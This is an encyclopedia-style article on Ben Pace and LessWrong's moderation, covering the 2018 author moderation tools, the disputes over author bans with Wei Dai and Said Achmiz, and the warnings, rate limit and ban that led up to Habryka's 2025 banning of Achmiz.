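# Ben Pace on LessWrong moderation and the norms for discussing AI risk

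## Ben Pace's role and how LessWrong is moderated

LessWrong is an online forum where people publish essays and argue about them in the comments. It was founded to discuss human rationality, or how to reach true beliefs and good decisions more reliably, but much of the public argument about the risks of artificial intelligence also takes place there. Ben Pace is one of its administrators and one of the three people who did most of the work to rebuild the site in 2017 and 2018. He moderates on a team led by Oliver Habryka, who has the final say.

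LessWrong's connection with AI goes back to its founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote about 700 blog posts on rationality between 2006 and 2009, now known as the Sequences, and then opened LessWrong for people who wanted to discuss them. In a footnote to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023), the site's lead admin at the time wrote that one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives was to help people think about AI by training them in rationality, and that the team running the site mostly wants powerful AI to turn out well. That team, now called Lightcone Infrastructure, also built the AI Alignment Forum, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page. The Alignment Forum hosts technical work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and it is integrated with LessWrong. Decisions about who may comment on LessWrong therefore partly determine who takes part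 in the AI safety debate.

The old site nearly became an archive. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another popular contributor, moved to a personal blog. By 2015, activity had shrunk to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong. The rebuilt site, LessWrong 2.0, opened in public beta on 20 September 2017. The announcement, *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), promised that veteran users would later vote on whether the new site should take over the lesswrong.com address, as an "escape valve" in case the redesign was a mistake.

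Vaniver (2018) called that vote in March 2018, in *Leaving beta*. Vaniver, a long-standing user, had taken on the job of rescuing the site about two years earlier. Regulars agreed that the old site felt abandoned, and newcomers who followed a link to the Sequences tended to look at the recent discussion and leave. The old code had also become hard to keep secure. Anyone with at least 1,000 karma (the score a user earns from other users' votes) could vote. If more than half voted no, the address would probably go to a static copy of the old posts. The move went ahead, though some commenters complained that the ballot had no "migrate later" option, and one came back after a week to find the vote closed.

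Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, remembers the vote as a choice between closing down and continuing "with me as head-admin". In the announcement, Vaniver had asked a narrower question, about the site's address and the new software. Vaniver credited the work to Habryka, Raymond Arnold and Pace, and did not propose any of them as head. Given that announcement, the vote is good evidence that established users wanted the new site, but weaker evidence that they meant to give one person final say over moderation.

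### Who decides

Habryka describes the site's historical standard as a "unilateral dictatorship" of the head admin, but in practice different people have held day-to-day authority. In early 2018 Habryka, Arnold, Pace and Vaniver worked out the rules for new moderation tools together, as Habryka (2018) explained in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. By 2023 the team lead was a moderator who goes by Ruby. Ruby told users that year that Ruby decided policy and norms, Arnold (who posts as Raemon) decided on new users, warnings and bans, and a third member, RobertM, was in charge of the code. Habryka ran Lightcone and no longer moderated daily, though he could fire Ruby or, in very exceptional cases, overrule Ruby's decisions. Pace was not in this core team of three. Ruby added that other Lightcone staff often gave their views on moderation and sometimes acted.

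Ruby wanted one named person to own each decision, so that users would know whom to hold responsible. Ruby also wanted team members to speak for themselves rather than give an official line, but admitted that this is awkward in moderation, where people need to know the rules. Anything Pace has written on moderation is therefore his own view unless he presents it as policy. Ruby wrote that LessWrong "is not a democracy" and that the team cares most about the opinions of people who share the site's values and contribute most to its intellectual progress.

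In 2025 Habryka was again making the hardest decisions himself. When he banned Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter whom Pace had warned at length seven years before, Habryka explained why he had not set up a court of impartial judges. He said good judges would need long experience with moderation and a salary that reflected it. In his experience, committee members make only half an effort because they have little stake in the result. He thinks institutions often choose panels because a panel's decisions are easier to defend, even if they aren't better. He preferred that users be able to argue with the person responsible, who might change his mind on the spot.

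Habryka did adopt some practices from courts. He promised to wait at least a few days, away from any active argument, before banning an established contributor. He encourages colleagues to publish their disagreements with him, and he intends to let banned users post a defence in nearly all cases. But users who still object cannot appeal to a higher authority within the site. They can complain to the moderators, write a post or leave. Beyond that, Habryka says, they could persuade Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator, or persuade Lightcone's board to replace Habryka as chief executive. He later accepted that Lightcone's bylaws might let him remove the other directors, which would weaken the second option, and he promised to check and correct this.

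### Pace's stated principles

In his profile, Pace describes himself as "an admin of LessWrong" and writes that he feels more hopeful about a situation when he understands it better. He also states that he has made no agreements whose existence he cannot mention, so readers need not wonder whether a secret contract explains his silence on a subject. He believes people should take responsibility for telling others accurately and honestly what they believe, in all conversations, and should cultivate "an active recklessness" about the social consequences.

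That last phrase requires more than not lying. Someone who keeps quiet to avoid a quarrel hasn't lied, but has still kept information from other people. Similarly, Pace recommended *The Big Short*, a film about investors who foresaw the 2008 financial crash, because its heroes test an unwelcome hypothesis while everyone around them urges them to ignore it.

Pace accepts recklessness about consequences but still wants people to be careful about their claims. When an acquaintance told him that a certain group was starting to look like a cult, Pace objected to the word. He thought the circle around the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had been naive about a man running a vast scam, whereas the leader of the Jonestown settlement cut people off from their families and had dissenters beaten in public. Pace thought people should oppose both groups and share information about the harm, but that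 calling both "cults" implies they went wrong in the same way and makes it harder for outsiders to work out what happened. He would rather critics describe what a group did.

### From first submission to site ban

A moderator must approve a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. Moderators look for a clear introduction, some grasp of basics such as reasoning in probabilities, and awareness of what people have already argued on the topic. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard because so many now join for that subject. Rejected submissions go on a public page without the author's name so that others can check the moderators' judgement. After the first approval, moderators monitor the user's next few submissions. The system flags users for another review if their karma turns negative or readers downvote several of their contributions in a row.

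Moderators also sort posts into the frontpage, which is the site's main shared listing, and personal blogs. A personal blog post stays in its author's own section, where almost any subject is acceptable, and visitors to the homepage do not see it by default. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator who had just moved a post off the frontpage, to some protest, explained that the split is meant to give readers one well-defined space where they will not stumble on political fights or the community's arguments about itself. The moderator contrasted this with a Facebook wall, where interesting discussion alternates with tribal conflict.

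Readers then vote, and the usual advice is to upvote what you want to see more of and downvote what you want to see less of. The weight of a user's vote depends on the votes they have received, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote. Comments have a second scale for agreement, so a reader can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. According to Habryka, admins look at who voted for what only when they investigate abuse such as mass downvoting.

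Karma is a less reliable guide to what the site thinks deep inside a long dispute. Habryka, who does not look at the vote data, guesses that about three replies down in the kind of thread that led to the Achmiz ban, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a handful of very active users. An author who sees heavy downvotes there may mistake a small group's reaction for the whole site's.

Moderators pick some posts for curation, a form of promotion that usually comes with a comment giving the reason. Authors with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts and ban people from commenting there.

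The guide lists four responses to a user's bad behaviour, in order of severity: a warning, a rate limit (a cap on how often the person may post or comment), a temporary ban and a full ban. A site ban also takes away the user's votes. Habryka wants most cases to end with a warning. In such a case, a moderator notices a thread going wrong and leaves a comment naming the bad pattern, the people involved take the advice, and the matter is settled in ten minutes. Pace posted an early list of warnings and bans, which is now marked defunct but still appears in the index on LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page. A public moderation log now lists deleted comments and bans.

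### The commenting guidelines

Under the short guidelines that come with Frontpage posts, commenters should aim to explain rather than persuade, and get curious about what the other person thinks when they disagree.

The first of these goes back to the start of the rebuilt site. An early statement of its plans, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, rules out articles written mainly for "rallying people to action, instead of explaining things to them". Under the frontpage guidelines of the 2017 beta, writers were to describe what they believed, why they believed it and what would change their minds, and to put less emphasis on telling readers what to do, because a description is easier to compare with evidence. The advice about curiosity applies the same idea to commenters, who can only guess which evidence bears on a view until they find out why someone holds it.

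These are advice, and the team has been reluctant to make them binding rules. Ruby (2023), in *Should LW have an official list of norms?*, argued against an official list even though several users wanted one. Ruby expected people to focus on satisfying the list instead of finding the truth. Users would accuse one another of breaking particular rules, and moderators would spend their time deciding whether some sentence had really been a straw man. Ruby also argued that people with new ideas often break a few rules and say some dumb things. Ruby trusted the combined judgement of voters more than the team's, and said that when moderators acted against a user, voters had nearly always downvoted that user already or the moderators were confident that they would.

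Habryka replied that he agreed people should ask what is true and not what the norms are, but he thought moderators need to set concrete rules where they can and should show how each rule follows from their understanding of good discussion. One commenter questioned the goal of seeking truth in general, arguing that some truths matter far more than others and that figuring out what is true about AI safety would be a better aim. Another answered that LessWrong exists to improve how people reason, and that reasoning is worth studying as a general skill even for someone who cares about only one subject.

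Ruby acknowledged a drawback to leaving the rules unwritten. A user can follow the posted guidelines and still get a warning, a rate limit and eventually a ban for not meeting a standard that the moderators recognise but have not spelled out.

### The "well-kept garden" argument

The team's case for strict standards comes from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, the first entry on LessWrong's *Moderation (topic)* page. The lead admin's promise in the guide to tend "our well-kept garden" refers to this essay.

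Yudkowsky argues that forums decline as bad commenters drive away the best members. Good discussion attracts knowledgeable people. Then a foolish and persistent commenter arrives and makes the discussion a little worse, doing the most damage if he is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to answer. When another such commenter joins, some of the members with the highest standards leave, because they have the best opportunities elsewhere. The average quality drops again, and the forum attracts weaker newcomers than it used to. No single step looks bad enough to justify a ban, so moderators who wait for an undeniable outrage act too late.

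He thinks they wait because they have learned from universities that censorship is a grave sin. But universities use fees and grades to keep disruptive people out before anyone has to silence them, and an open forum has no such barriers. He also blames an egalitarian instinct to stop any leader from gaining too much power. He wants members to back their moderators, and ordinary users to downvote poor comments without fearing that this makes them censors. He worries less about bad moderators, because members can always leave.

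Yudkowsky bases all this on his own experience of online communities and does not count forums that moderated heavily and died anyway. The mechanism is plausible, but it assumes that moderators can tell a fool from an unwelcome critic, and much of LessWrong's conflict over moderation is about that distinction. The essay does not settle what standard to apply. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, Arnold (2023) was still listing basic questions for the team to answer, including which philosophical foundations the site could take for granted and how much of the existing AI discussion a commenter should know.

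The freedom to leave is also a weaker safeguard on LessWrong than on a hobby forum. Habryka says this freedom is the main reason he is comfortable governing with few checks, and tells users that giving up LessWrong is probably not a big deal for them. That seems right for a casual reader, but someone who works on AI safety would be leaving a place where many of their colleagues argue.

Habryka fears that LessWrong could slide into sneering, where critics tear things down without saying what is wrong with them, and people with new ideas stop posting. He also fears the opposite, which he calls the "LinkedIn attractor", where members protect one another's reputations and nobody says anything critical. Many users told him that Achmiz's blunt comments kept LessWrong from becoming like that. Habryka agreed that the comments helped, but he still banned Achmiz.

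## Authors' power to delete comments and ban commenters

Authors with enough karma can delete comments on their posts and ban commenters without a moderator's permission. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, thinks this lets authors ban the people best placed to correct them. Pace has defended the power at length, though he admits that it can suppress criticism.

### The 2018 design

Habryka introduced the tools in February 2018 in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. He had planned since before the open beta to let trusted users moderate their own pages, partly so that different discussion cultures would compete on one site. The frontpage made this harder. Habryka, Arnold, Pace and Vaniver thought that, as a public forum, it should reflect the views of the whole community and not only of the people who write posts. But they also wanted the best authors to feel safe posting.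 If authors lost control of a post's comments whenever a moderator promoted it, promotion might feel like a punishment.

They compromised on karma thresholds. Users with 100 karma could moderate comments on their personal blog posts, and users with 2,000 could moderate comments on all their posts, including those on the frontpage. An author with 500 karma would lose this control when a post moved to the frontpage. These were the thresholds at launch, and Habryka expected to raise the upper one once the team had imported votes from the old site. Authors were still using these powers in 2025.

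Authors first had to declare one of three moderation styles. "Easy Going" authors delete only obvious spam and trolling, while "Norm Enforcing" authors try to uphold particular rules. Under "Reign of Terror", an author deletes anything they judge annoying or counterproductive. Authors could add guidelines of their own, and the site shows the policy below the box where a reader types a comment. An author could then take four kinds of action:

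- delete a comment, with or without a public notice and a reason
- delete a comment and all the replies to it without leaving a trace, with the option of sending the commenter a private reason
- ban a user from commenting on one post
- ban a user from commenting on any of the author's posts

Anyone who lost a comment automatically received a private message with its text, so a critic could post the argument elsewhere without rewriting it.

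The team calls the larger idea an "archipelago", one site with many islands, each with its own rules of conversation. Habryka argues that this leads to fewer site bans. If an author can't stand a certain commenter, the two can stay apart while the commenter keeps commenting elsewhere on the site. Without that option, the admins would have to act, and they have blunter tools and much less time than all the authors combined.

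Said Achmiz complained that letting authors moderate their own posts made commenting more work, because before commenting anywhere he had to keep in mind the site's rules, its half-explained norms and the preferences of whoever wrote the post. He pointed to a recent post whose only guideline was that the author would delete anything he judged counterproductive. Achmiz argued that commenters can't tell from this what will be deleted, so they have little reason to write anything that takes effort.

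### The first objections

Achmiz was also the first to object in 2018. He worried most that authors could remove comments and ban people invisibly. He said the site should at least have a public log of all such actions, and pointed out that Scott Alexander kept a public register of bans even on his personal blog, which openly had a "Reign of Terror" policy. Habryka had not thought of a log, but he liked the idea and said Pace and Arnold seemed to like it too. The team later built one.

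Another commenter doubted that a log would help much, since few people reading a post would go to a central page to look up its author's bans. Habryka agreed that this was not ideal transparency, but compared the log to accounting records, which people consult when they suspect something has gone wrong. Achmiz suggested putting a button on each post that opened its moderation history. The log has also had gaps. A user who checked it years later could see only ten deleted comments and could not find bans they remembered. A team member explained that the buttons for loading more had been lost in a redesign. The log makes it harder to moderate in secret, but someone who reads a post with no objections under it still can't tell whether anyone had objections.

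A second objection concerned the team's motive. One commenter wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had made blocking and traceless deletion a condition of taking part, and that the 2,000-karma threshold happened to include him while excluding most other frontpage authors. The commenter thought the bargain was probably worth it because Yudkowsky's writing was so popular, but didn't want the team to present it as a matter of principle.

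Habryka accepted part of this charge. Yudkowsky was only happy to cross-post to the site if he could delete comments, and Habryka called that "a big consideration". But he said he had wanted authors to moderate their personal blogs before he discussed the new site with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had not asked for control over frontpage posts either; that came from wanting to promote good posts without taking power away from their authors. Yudkowsky did ask for traceless deletion. Habryka had also considered it for handling spam, citing a repeat offender who had left over 100 comments on a single post, but he did not expect that the team would have built it in that form without Yudkowsky. The charge therefore holds for traceless deletion, which is what Achmiz had objected to, and is much weaker for the rest.

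### The ban that reopened the argument

The argument started again in June 2025, in the comments under Habryka's 2018 announcement. Gordon Worley had published a post sympathetic to religion, and Achmiz replied that organised religions spread very harmful falsehoods. Worley banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Wei Dai pointed out that Achmiz's comment had a score of 39, was the top comment on the post and ranked sixth among popular comments on the whole site.

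Pace joined the debate while on holiday and argued from general principles for a while before he learned what had started it. He had seen Achmiz's comment in the list of top comments, read the first few paragraphs of the post, and voted to agree with the comment. He stood by that vote after later reading the whole post. He still thought Worley was entitled to ban Achmiz "for being a repeatedly obtuse yet snide commenter". Pace had already been thinking of making the same point himself, so he did not think the site depended on Achmiz to make it.

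Achmiz denied that other critics would fill the gap. He said he often read bad posts, held back so that someone else could object, and then saw that nobody did. Neither he nor Pace counted cases, so both were relying on their impressions of the site. The example shows that Pace thinks an author may reasonably ban someone whose criticism is correct, if dealing with that person is unpleasant enough.

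### Pace's concession and his alternatives

Wei Dai's basic objection was that authors deciding whether to ban a critic must judge that critic when they are most likely to be biased, and are tempted to silence whoever argues against them best. He did not trust himself with the power and had more or less committed never to use it except on obvious spam. Habryka replied that a ban doesn't silence anyone, because the critic can still write a separate post, which more people will see anyway. Wei Dai called a ban a localised silencing that also discourages other critics and makes any remaining criticism harder to find.

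Pace disagreed with Habryka and said he did worry that bans suppress criticism. He added that an author may find it hard to admit wanting to suppress criticism, because LessWrong disapproves of it so strongly. He would probably want to take the power to ban away from anyone who banned many good contributors. In this first comment he called it "a good default to not allow" author bans, though he also gave reasons for allowing them.

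His main reason was that people have quarrels which moderators can't see. He knew of one occasional commenter who, he believed, had stolen money from another. The second person might hate having the first reply to all their posts, even if the replies looked reasonable. Bad romantic breakups and dishonourable business dealings cause similar problems. The author could take each case to the moderators, but Pace thought many would stop posting instead, because writing to a near-stranger about a private conflict is much more trouble than pressing a button. At LessOnline, an in-person event, he had told people running sessions that they could ask particular people to stay away.

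Pace then suggested some ways to limit the damage:

- Authors would give a reason for each ban, and moderators could override it.
- Banned users could still comment, but in a collapsed section below the main discussion.
- Authors would have a budget for bans, and banning someone with high karma would cost more.
- The site would show response posts on the original post, above the comments.

Pace was most excited by the last of these. A critic barred from the comments would have somewhere more prominent than a comment to post their criticism, and the author would not have to encounter them in every thread. He said he didn't mind such criticism existing, only having to read it to follow the other comments.

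Achmiz thought this would make things worse. He imagined someone calling Pace's latest post dumb in the title of a one-paragraph response post, displayed at the top of the page. He also argued that posts are a poor medium for criticism. Comments can take up fifteen points in parallel and anyone can correct a mistake immediately, whereas an exchange of posts is slow, hard to follow, and takes enough effort that many people with something useful to add won't bother. Pace conceded that replying by post has many weaknesses compared with arguing in the comments. That weakens the main safeguard he and Habryka rely on. Wei Dai worried most that nobody would write a whole post to make a small criticism, such as pointing out an obvious error or an unclear passage. Pace answered that many readers can spot a basic mistake, and that someone with a rarer insight could earn plenty of karma by writing it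 up.

### Muting or separate conversations

Wei Dai and Achmiz asked why an author couldn't just ignore an unwelcome commenter. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, has a button that collapses a chosen user's comments, and Achmiz thought the main site could add one too. The author wouldn't have to see the criticism, and everyone else could still read it.

Pace replied that they were picturing an exchange between two people, while a comment section is a group conversation. He compared muting to one person ignoring another in a company of six. When the ignored person says something, others respond to it and the discussion changes direction, so the person ignoring them has to deal with the effects of a remark they never saw. Or the author goes quiet whenever the muted person appears, others learn not to reply to that person, and the muted person is gradually excluded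 without knowing why. Pace thought it more natural to have two conversations, one of them without the person the author wants to avoid.

Wei Dai then changed the proposal to fit that description. Each author would have a mute list. Comments from people on the list, and all replies to those comments, would be hidden from the author and flagged for everyone else. The page would then hold two separate conversations, one flagged and one not. Pace still preferred everyone to see the same page, because people find it easier to talk when they know what the others have read. Habryka added that flags would clutter the comments and feel like a mark of shame, so authors would be afraid to use them. Wei Dai answered that any scheme short of silencing people leaves some participants knowing things that others don't. For example, an author who bans a critic may never read the critic's response post.

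Wei Dai's version answers much of Pace's objection because it creates two groups. It also resembles Pace's own suggestion of a collapsed section for banned users. They still disagree about how easily readers should be able to find the second conversation, and whether the author should decide. Wei Dai thought Habryka trusted authors more than he did. He suspected that people insist on bans because of ego and status, and that the team was accommodating them to keep them on the site. Pace said this was a fair hypothesis to consider but that he had explained his actual reasons at length.

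### How often authors ban, and who checks

Pace also argued that the harm was tiny. He guessed that authors had made between 30 and 100 absolute bans in about seven years, on a site with around 4,000 logged-in users a week. He thought good commenters would hardly notice even ten times as many.

Earlier in the thread, Habryka had said that authors almost never ban anyone, and Wei Dai had asked why moderators could not approve each ban in advance. If Pace's guess is right, moderators would have between four and fourteen cases a year, which does not sound like much work for a team that already reviews new users every week. But Pace was mainly concerned about authors who would never send the request, and a small number of cases doesn't make asking easier for them. The number of bans is also an incomplete measure of their effect, because losing one prolific critic may matter more than losing fifty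 people who seldom comment, and because some people may keep quiet for fear of a ban. Habryka agreed that such hidden effects are always worth considering, but did not believe they were large here.

Wei Dai asked what limits applied to authors, for instance whether they could ban their most effective critics. Pace replied with a hypothetical case in which Andrew publishes a big new theory of rationality and Bob, Charlie and Dave each write a decisive critique. Andrew then deletes the critiques and bans all three critics. Pace would probably let this stand, because he would expect the three to publish their critiques together and get more karma than Andrew did. If Bob were the only critic and left the site after his ban, Pace might take away Andrew's power to ban, and he would write to Bob to thank him and encourage him to come back.

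So Pace's test is whether the criticism survives somewhere on LessWrong, with little regard for Andrew's motive. This fits the 2018 design, which returns Bob's text to him in a private message. But Andrew does the same thing to Bob in both cases, and whether Andrew keeps his power depends on how many other critics he has and what they do next. The test also works badly if Bob stays on the site but never reposts his critique, because no angry departure alerts the moderators and readers of Andrew's theory never see what was wrong with it.

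Pace was less sure about an author who enforces rules more strictly against critics than against supporters. He hoped the team would notice and counteract the bias, but accepted that some users might have to put up with the annoyance. He thought an author who banned everyone who offended them would need to ban more than 30 people, because good comments on LessWrong so often lower someone's standing. The team would step in after about five bans.

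Wei Dai had expected written guidelines to apply to these cases. If the team wanted authors to use the tool, he said, it would surely have written some. Pace thought the answers depended too much on how each situation developed. Achmiz tested the system by banning a new user he knew nothing about, and was not asked for a reason. Habryka said he looked over the bans every week or so and would ignore one like that. He would notice if an author banned an active commenter who regularly pushed back on that author's kind of post, but would probably act only if the author made several such bans. He refused to require a reason for each ban because he was nearly certain that authors would then stop using the feature.

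### Retaliation against authors who ban

Pace thinks the greater danger is that authors are afraid to moderate at all. In his experience, good spaces usually fail to exist because people punish whoever tries to look after them. He therefore asked users not to retaliate. He used "retaliation" to mean actions that predictably make an author feel that banning people is illegitimate in general, or that it will damage their reputation whatever the reason.

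Pace did not object to all criticism of bans. He thought someone could argue that one ban was a mistake while making clear that they accepted others, but that this was harder for the person who had just been banned. He compared a banned person's public protest to complaining loudly whenever someone keeps their distance from you. They may dislike your smell or think your job is unethical, and a public protest makes it harder for them to act on that. Wei Dai replied that if he had checked his own biases and still believed an author was suppressing valuable criticism, he saw no reason not to say so publicly. Pace said he had been talking about people in general, not critics. But someone banned for criticising a post is both a critic and a person the author wants to avoid, and Pace's comparison only addresses the author's wish to avoid them.

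Zack Davis, who had defended Achmiz, asked for a rule stating which complaints were forbidden. Pace preferred to judge some cases by their results. In one hypothetical case, an author bans a critic, the critic and some friends call the author a coward elsewhere on the site, and other authors then stop moderating. Pace could not say which comment had broken a rule, and he did not want to outlaw criticism that might sometimes be deserved. Davis answered that moderators who judge by whether people feel comfortable give control to anyone who says they don't. He opposed author bans but liked that they applied to everyone in the same way.

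Pace's standard alarmed even an author who had used the tool to ban Achmiz, since someone judging by outcomes can pick whichever outcome they prefer. Pace then said that he didn't want to forbid everything that makes authors feel bad about their bans, and that he would probably reverse the bans himself if someone had banned all of the site's top 20 authors. Authors still don't know how many critics they may ban, and banned critics don't know how loudly they may complain. Pace left the argument after spending, by his estimate, more than 40 hours on it that month. Later in 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site.

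### A blog's rules on a shared forum

After being banned by an author in November 2025, Wei Dai further argued that LessWrong looks like a forum but gives authors a blogger's powers. Bloggers moderate their own blogs, while forums usually have separate moderators who don't moderate disputes they are involved in. LessWrong puts everyone's posts in one shared list overseen by the same team, and its newly redesigned feed did not show whose moderation policy applied to a reply. Wei Dai added that authors almost never ban an admin, so the people who run the system hear about authors' frustrations directly but seldom learn what a ban feels like.

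Habryka said the missing notice was a bug that the team would fix. He also argued that people are used to this arrangement, since authors on Facebook, Twitter and Substack can moderate replies to their posts. That answers the complaint that users will be confused. It does less to reconcile authors' powers with the 2018 aim of a frontpage that belongs to the whole community, because a Substack writer has no such duty to the other people on Substack.

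Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky to reconsider his original request. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had not brought him back to LessWrong. He had also refrained from deleting comments he considered elaborate misreadings of his work, because he did not expect the audience to sympathise. Wei Dai took the low use of the tools as a reason to give them up. Habryka instead concluded that repeated protests had made authors afraid to use them.

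## Warnings, bans and the norms for disagreement

Moderators issue warnings and bans in addition to the bans that authors impose. In March 2018 Pace started a public list of the moderators' actions, with a link to the thread where each one happened. He included only people who had been fairly active. Most bans fall on brand-new users who break the rules in their first comments, so the list doesn't show how often the team bans people. It was more useful as a set of precedents, since readers could follow a link to see what an established user had done wrong. The list was last updated in 2021, and the team later added a notice that it had abandoned the list, without saying why.

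The list therefore ends before the heaviest penalties in the Said Achmiz case, which took the moderators hundreds of hours. Pace gave Achmiz an official warning in 2018, Arnold limited his commenting in 2023, and Habryka banned him for three years in 2025.

### Pace's 2018 warning

Moderators had already warned Achmiz once, in 2017, after he wrote that a conversation technique's origin at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs rationality workshops, was "an anti-endorsement". They wanted him to be more tactful. Achmiz answered that taking so much care over tone would make commenting not worth the effort. According to Habryka, Achmiz neither changed his style nor left, and nobody banned him.

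Pace's warning came out of a dispute under *Zetetic Explanation*, an essay by Benjamin Hoffman. Hoffman complained that conventional teaching is unconnected to how students get by in ordinary life, and also that it doesn't resemble the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted the two complaints side by side and added only "Hm." When Hoffman asked for his best guess at what the passage meant, Achmiz said he had assumed Hoffman meant what he wrote, which seemed contradictory. He then added that time-travel stories and Robinson Crusoe are fiction. They went on to argue about whether Hoffman's explanation of yeast would enable a reader to make decent cider.

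Pace spent hours trying to state Achmiz's view in terms that Achmiz himself would accept, which LessWrong users call passing someone's Ideological Turing Test. Then he explained why he was going to stop. He argued that a forum needs both people who produce ideas and people who test them, and that fixing one side without the other doesn't solve the problem. He compared this to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

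Pace promised that he, Habryka and Arnold would build a better system for rewarding powerful criticism. Weighted karma and curation were a start. Pace said Achmiz was right to worry about standards until the system was finished, and that his comments often contained very good ideas. But the comments took little effort to write and felt very aggressive to Pace, the other moderators and most of the writers he had talked to. Pace thought they would destroy the site's ability to produce ideas before the team had organised the testing.

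A week later, after talking to the other moderators, he made the warning official. He said there was a place for Achmiz's way of communicating, but that LessWrong wasn't it. A second official warning would bring a one-month suspension. Achmiz would get that warning if he had a long exchange with another writer in which he mainly asked for a lot of "interpretive labour" and didn't provide the same in return. Interpretive labour is the work of figuring out what another person means, or of making oneself understood.

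A single blunt question or harsh verdict would not break this rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to the thread that prompted it. Habryka later wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much cognitive labour there. In his reply to the ban, Achmiz counted over a dozen further comments in which he had explained himself, totalling almost 6,000 words. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, adds in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), an 18,000-word attack on the ban, that Habryka had praised one of those comments at the time and suggested making it a separate post. So Habryka's description is wrong. But Davis also thinks Hoffman was particularly annoyed that Achmiz gave no feedback when Pace tried to restate Achmiz's view. Achmiz worked hard to explain himself but did much less to help others check whether they had understood him. Pace's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as providing the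 same in return.

Pace also objected partly to the timing of harsh criticism, which came before the site could cope with it. By 2023 Arnold thought LessWrong was more stable and worried less that annoying commenters would kill it completely, but he still had the concerns of 2018 and basically stood by Pace's warning. He also thought Achmiz could do as much good in a similar style that did less harm, a reason that doesn't depend on how fragile the site is.

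According to Arnold's summary of the talks, Achmiz thought the moderators' norms either made no sense or were actively harmful, and that his own style was important for finding the truth. He wouldn't change it in general, but he would stop commenting in specific ways if the moderators gave him specific rules. Arnold vaguely recalled that Achmiz then followed Pace's rule for a couple of years. Habryka remembers no change, and says the moderators didn't have the energy to pursue the matter again. He doesn't list a one-month suspension in his history of the case.

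### The 2023 rate limit

The next penalty followed a conflict between Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, a popular author who wanted moderators to enforce good argument much more strictly and to correct misrepresentations within about a day. The two men drew more complaints than almost anyone else on the site. Arnold's *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)* (2023) temporarily banned both until they credibly promised to change, accepted a technical limit, or gave up commenting on other people's posts.

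Arnold thought Achmiz and Sabien both generally obeyed the rules, and that this was part of the difficulty. The rules were meant for people who slip up on a bad day, while these two were each "trying pretty hard to be good citizen in another country". Another moderator agreed with RobertM on the facts, but guessed that Achmiz would have appealed against RobertM's judgement and Sabien against the other moderator's.

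Arnold usually found Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post worthwhile, but thought the long disputes afterwards did damage. He considered a word limit that would apply once readers downvoted Achmiz heavily, and an alert to authors who had repeatedly downvoted him. In the end, Achmiz could write only three comments per post per week for three months. This limit fits Arnold's diagnosis well, since it leaves room for an opening question but cuts off a long dispute.

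Pace's contribution to the verdict favoured Achmiz, who had helped to build and maintain GreaterWrong and a website for reading the Sequences. Pace wrote that, outside Lightcone and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nobody had done more to keep the Sequences and LessWrong alive. Arnold agreed and added this to his reasons for not simply banning Achmiz. Habryka later said that such work had raised the threshold for a ban very substantially, and gave a general guideline that people who help LessWrong in other ways get to be "a bit more of a dick, for longer".

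### Habryka's case for the ban

*Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* describes how a bad thread usually goes. Achmiz asks an author a question that sounds innocent but implies negligence. The author writes a long answer, which Achmiz dismisses. When someone asks what standard he is applying, he denies judging anyone. The author gives up and may never post again.

Habryka guessed that a good answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. The critic can leave whenever he likes, but the author feels responsible for replying, so a persistent critic can wear out almost any author, however good the post is. Habryka had seen similar questions do no harm in mathematics departments, where people can hear the tone and anyone who keeps asking easily answered questions loses standing. Achmiz objected that his own questions were not easily answered. He suggested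 someone count how many of his requests for examples had received a ready reply, but he gave no figure.

Habryka also argued that veiled aggression needs a heavier penalty than open aggression because it is harder to prove. If breaking a rule is worth *x* to someone whom moderators catch with probability *p*, the penalty must exceed *x*/*p* to deter them. This is standard reasoning about deterrence, but it leaves out the chance of punishing someone who did nothing wrong. That chance is highest when intentions are hardest to read, and those are the cases where Habryka wants the heaviest penalties.

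Habryka thinks authors could not just ignore Achmiz, because Achmiz had written in 2020 that an author who doesn't answer a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". Davis objects that Achmiz explained the same day that the answer could come later or from somebody else, and in 2023 told people to downvote and ignore comments they thought useless. Habryka linked to the first explanation in a footnote, but the quotation alone would give most readers a harsher view of Achmiz. Still, Achmiz told Davis that readers will rightly think less of an author who habitually leaves good criticism unanswered. The pressure Habryka describes is therefore real, although Achmiz never claimed that authors had to answer everything.

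According to Habryka, Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the rate limit and then went back to calling for people to censure authors who used their moderation tools. Achmiz denied ever calling for this and said he had only argued for his views.

Habryka drew guidelines for everyone else from the case. Under these guidelines, users are partly responsible for what others read into their comments, especially when many people misread a comment in the same way and the misreading helps the commenter in a dispute. Users should not try to win arguments by outlasting people. Moderators may also "police the vibe" of comments without explaining exactly which words created it. Achmiz had two weeks to reply under the announcement. Habryka never switched on the ban in the software, because he trusted Achmiz to stay away.

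### Offence and passive aggression

Pace does not require comments to be inoffensive. During the 2025 argument over author bans, Wei Dai said that offence is about status, and that strong criticism almost always offends because it implies that its target deserves less standing for having written something badly flawed. He doubted that anyone could rewrite Achmiz's comment on religion to be equally critical without offending the author. Pace replied that some of his favourite comments on LessWrong were offensive in this sense. He said that authors could ask for gentler discussion on their own posts, but the moderators weren't asking for it everywhere.

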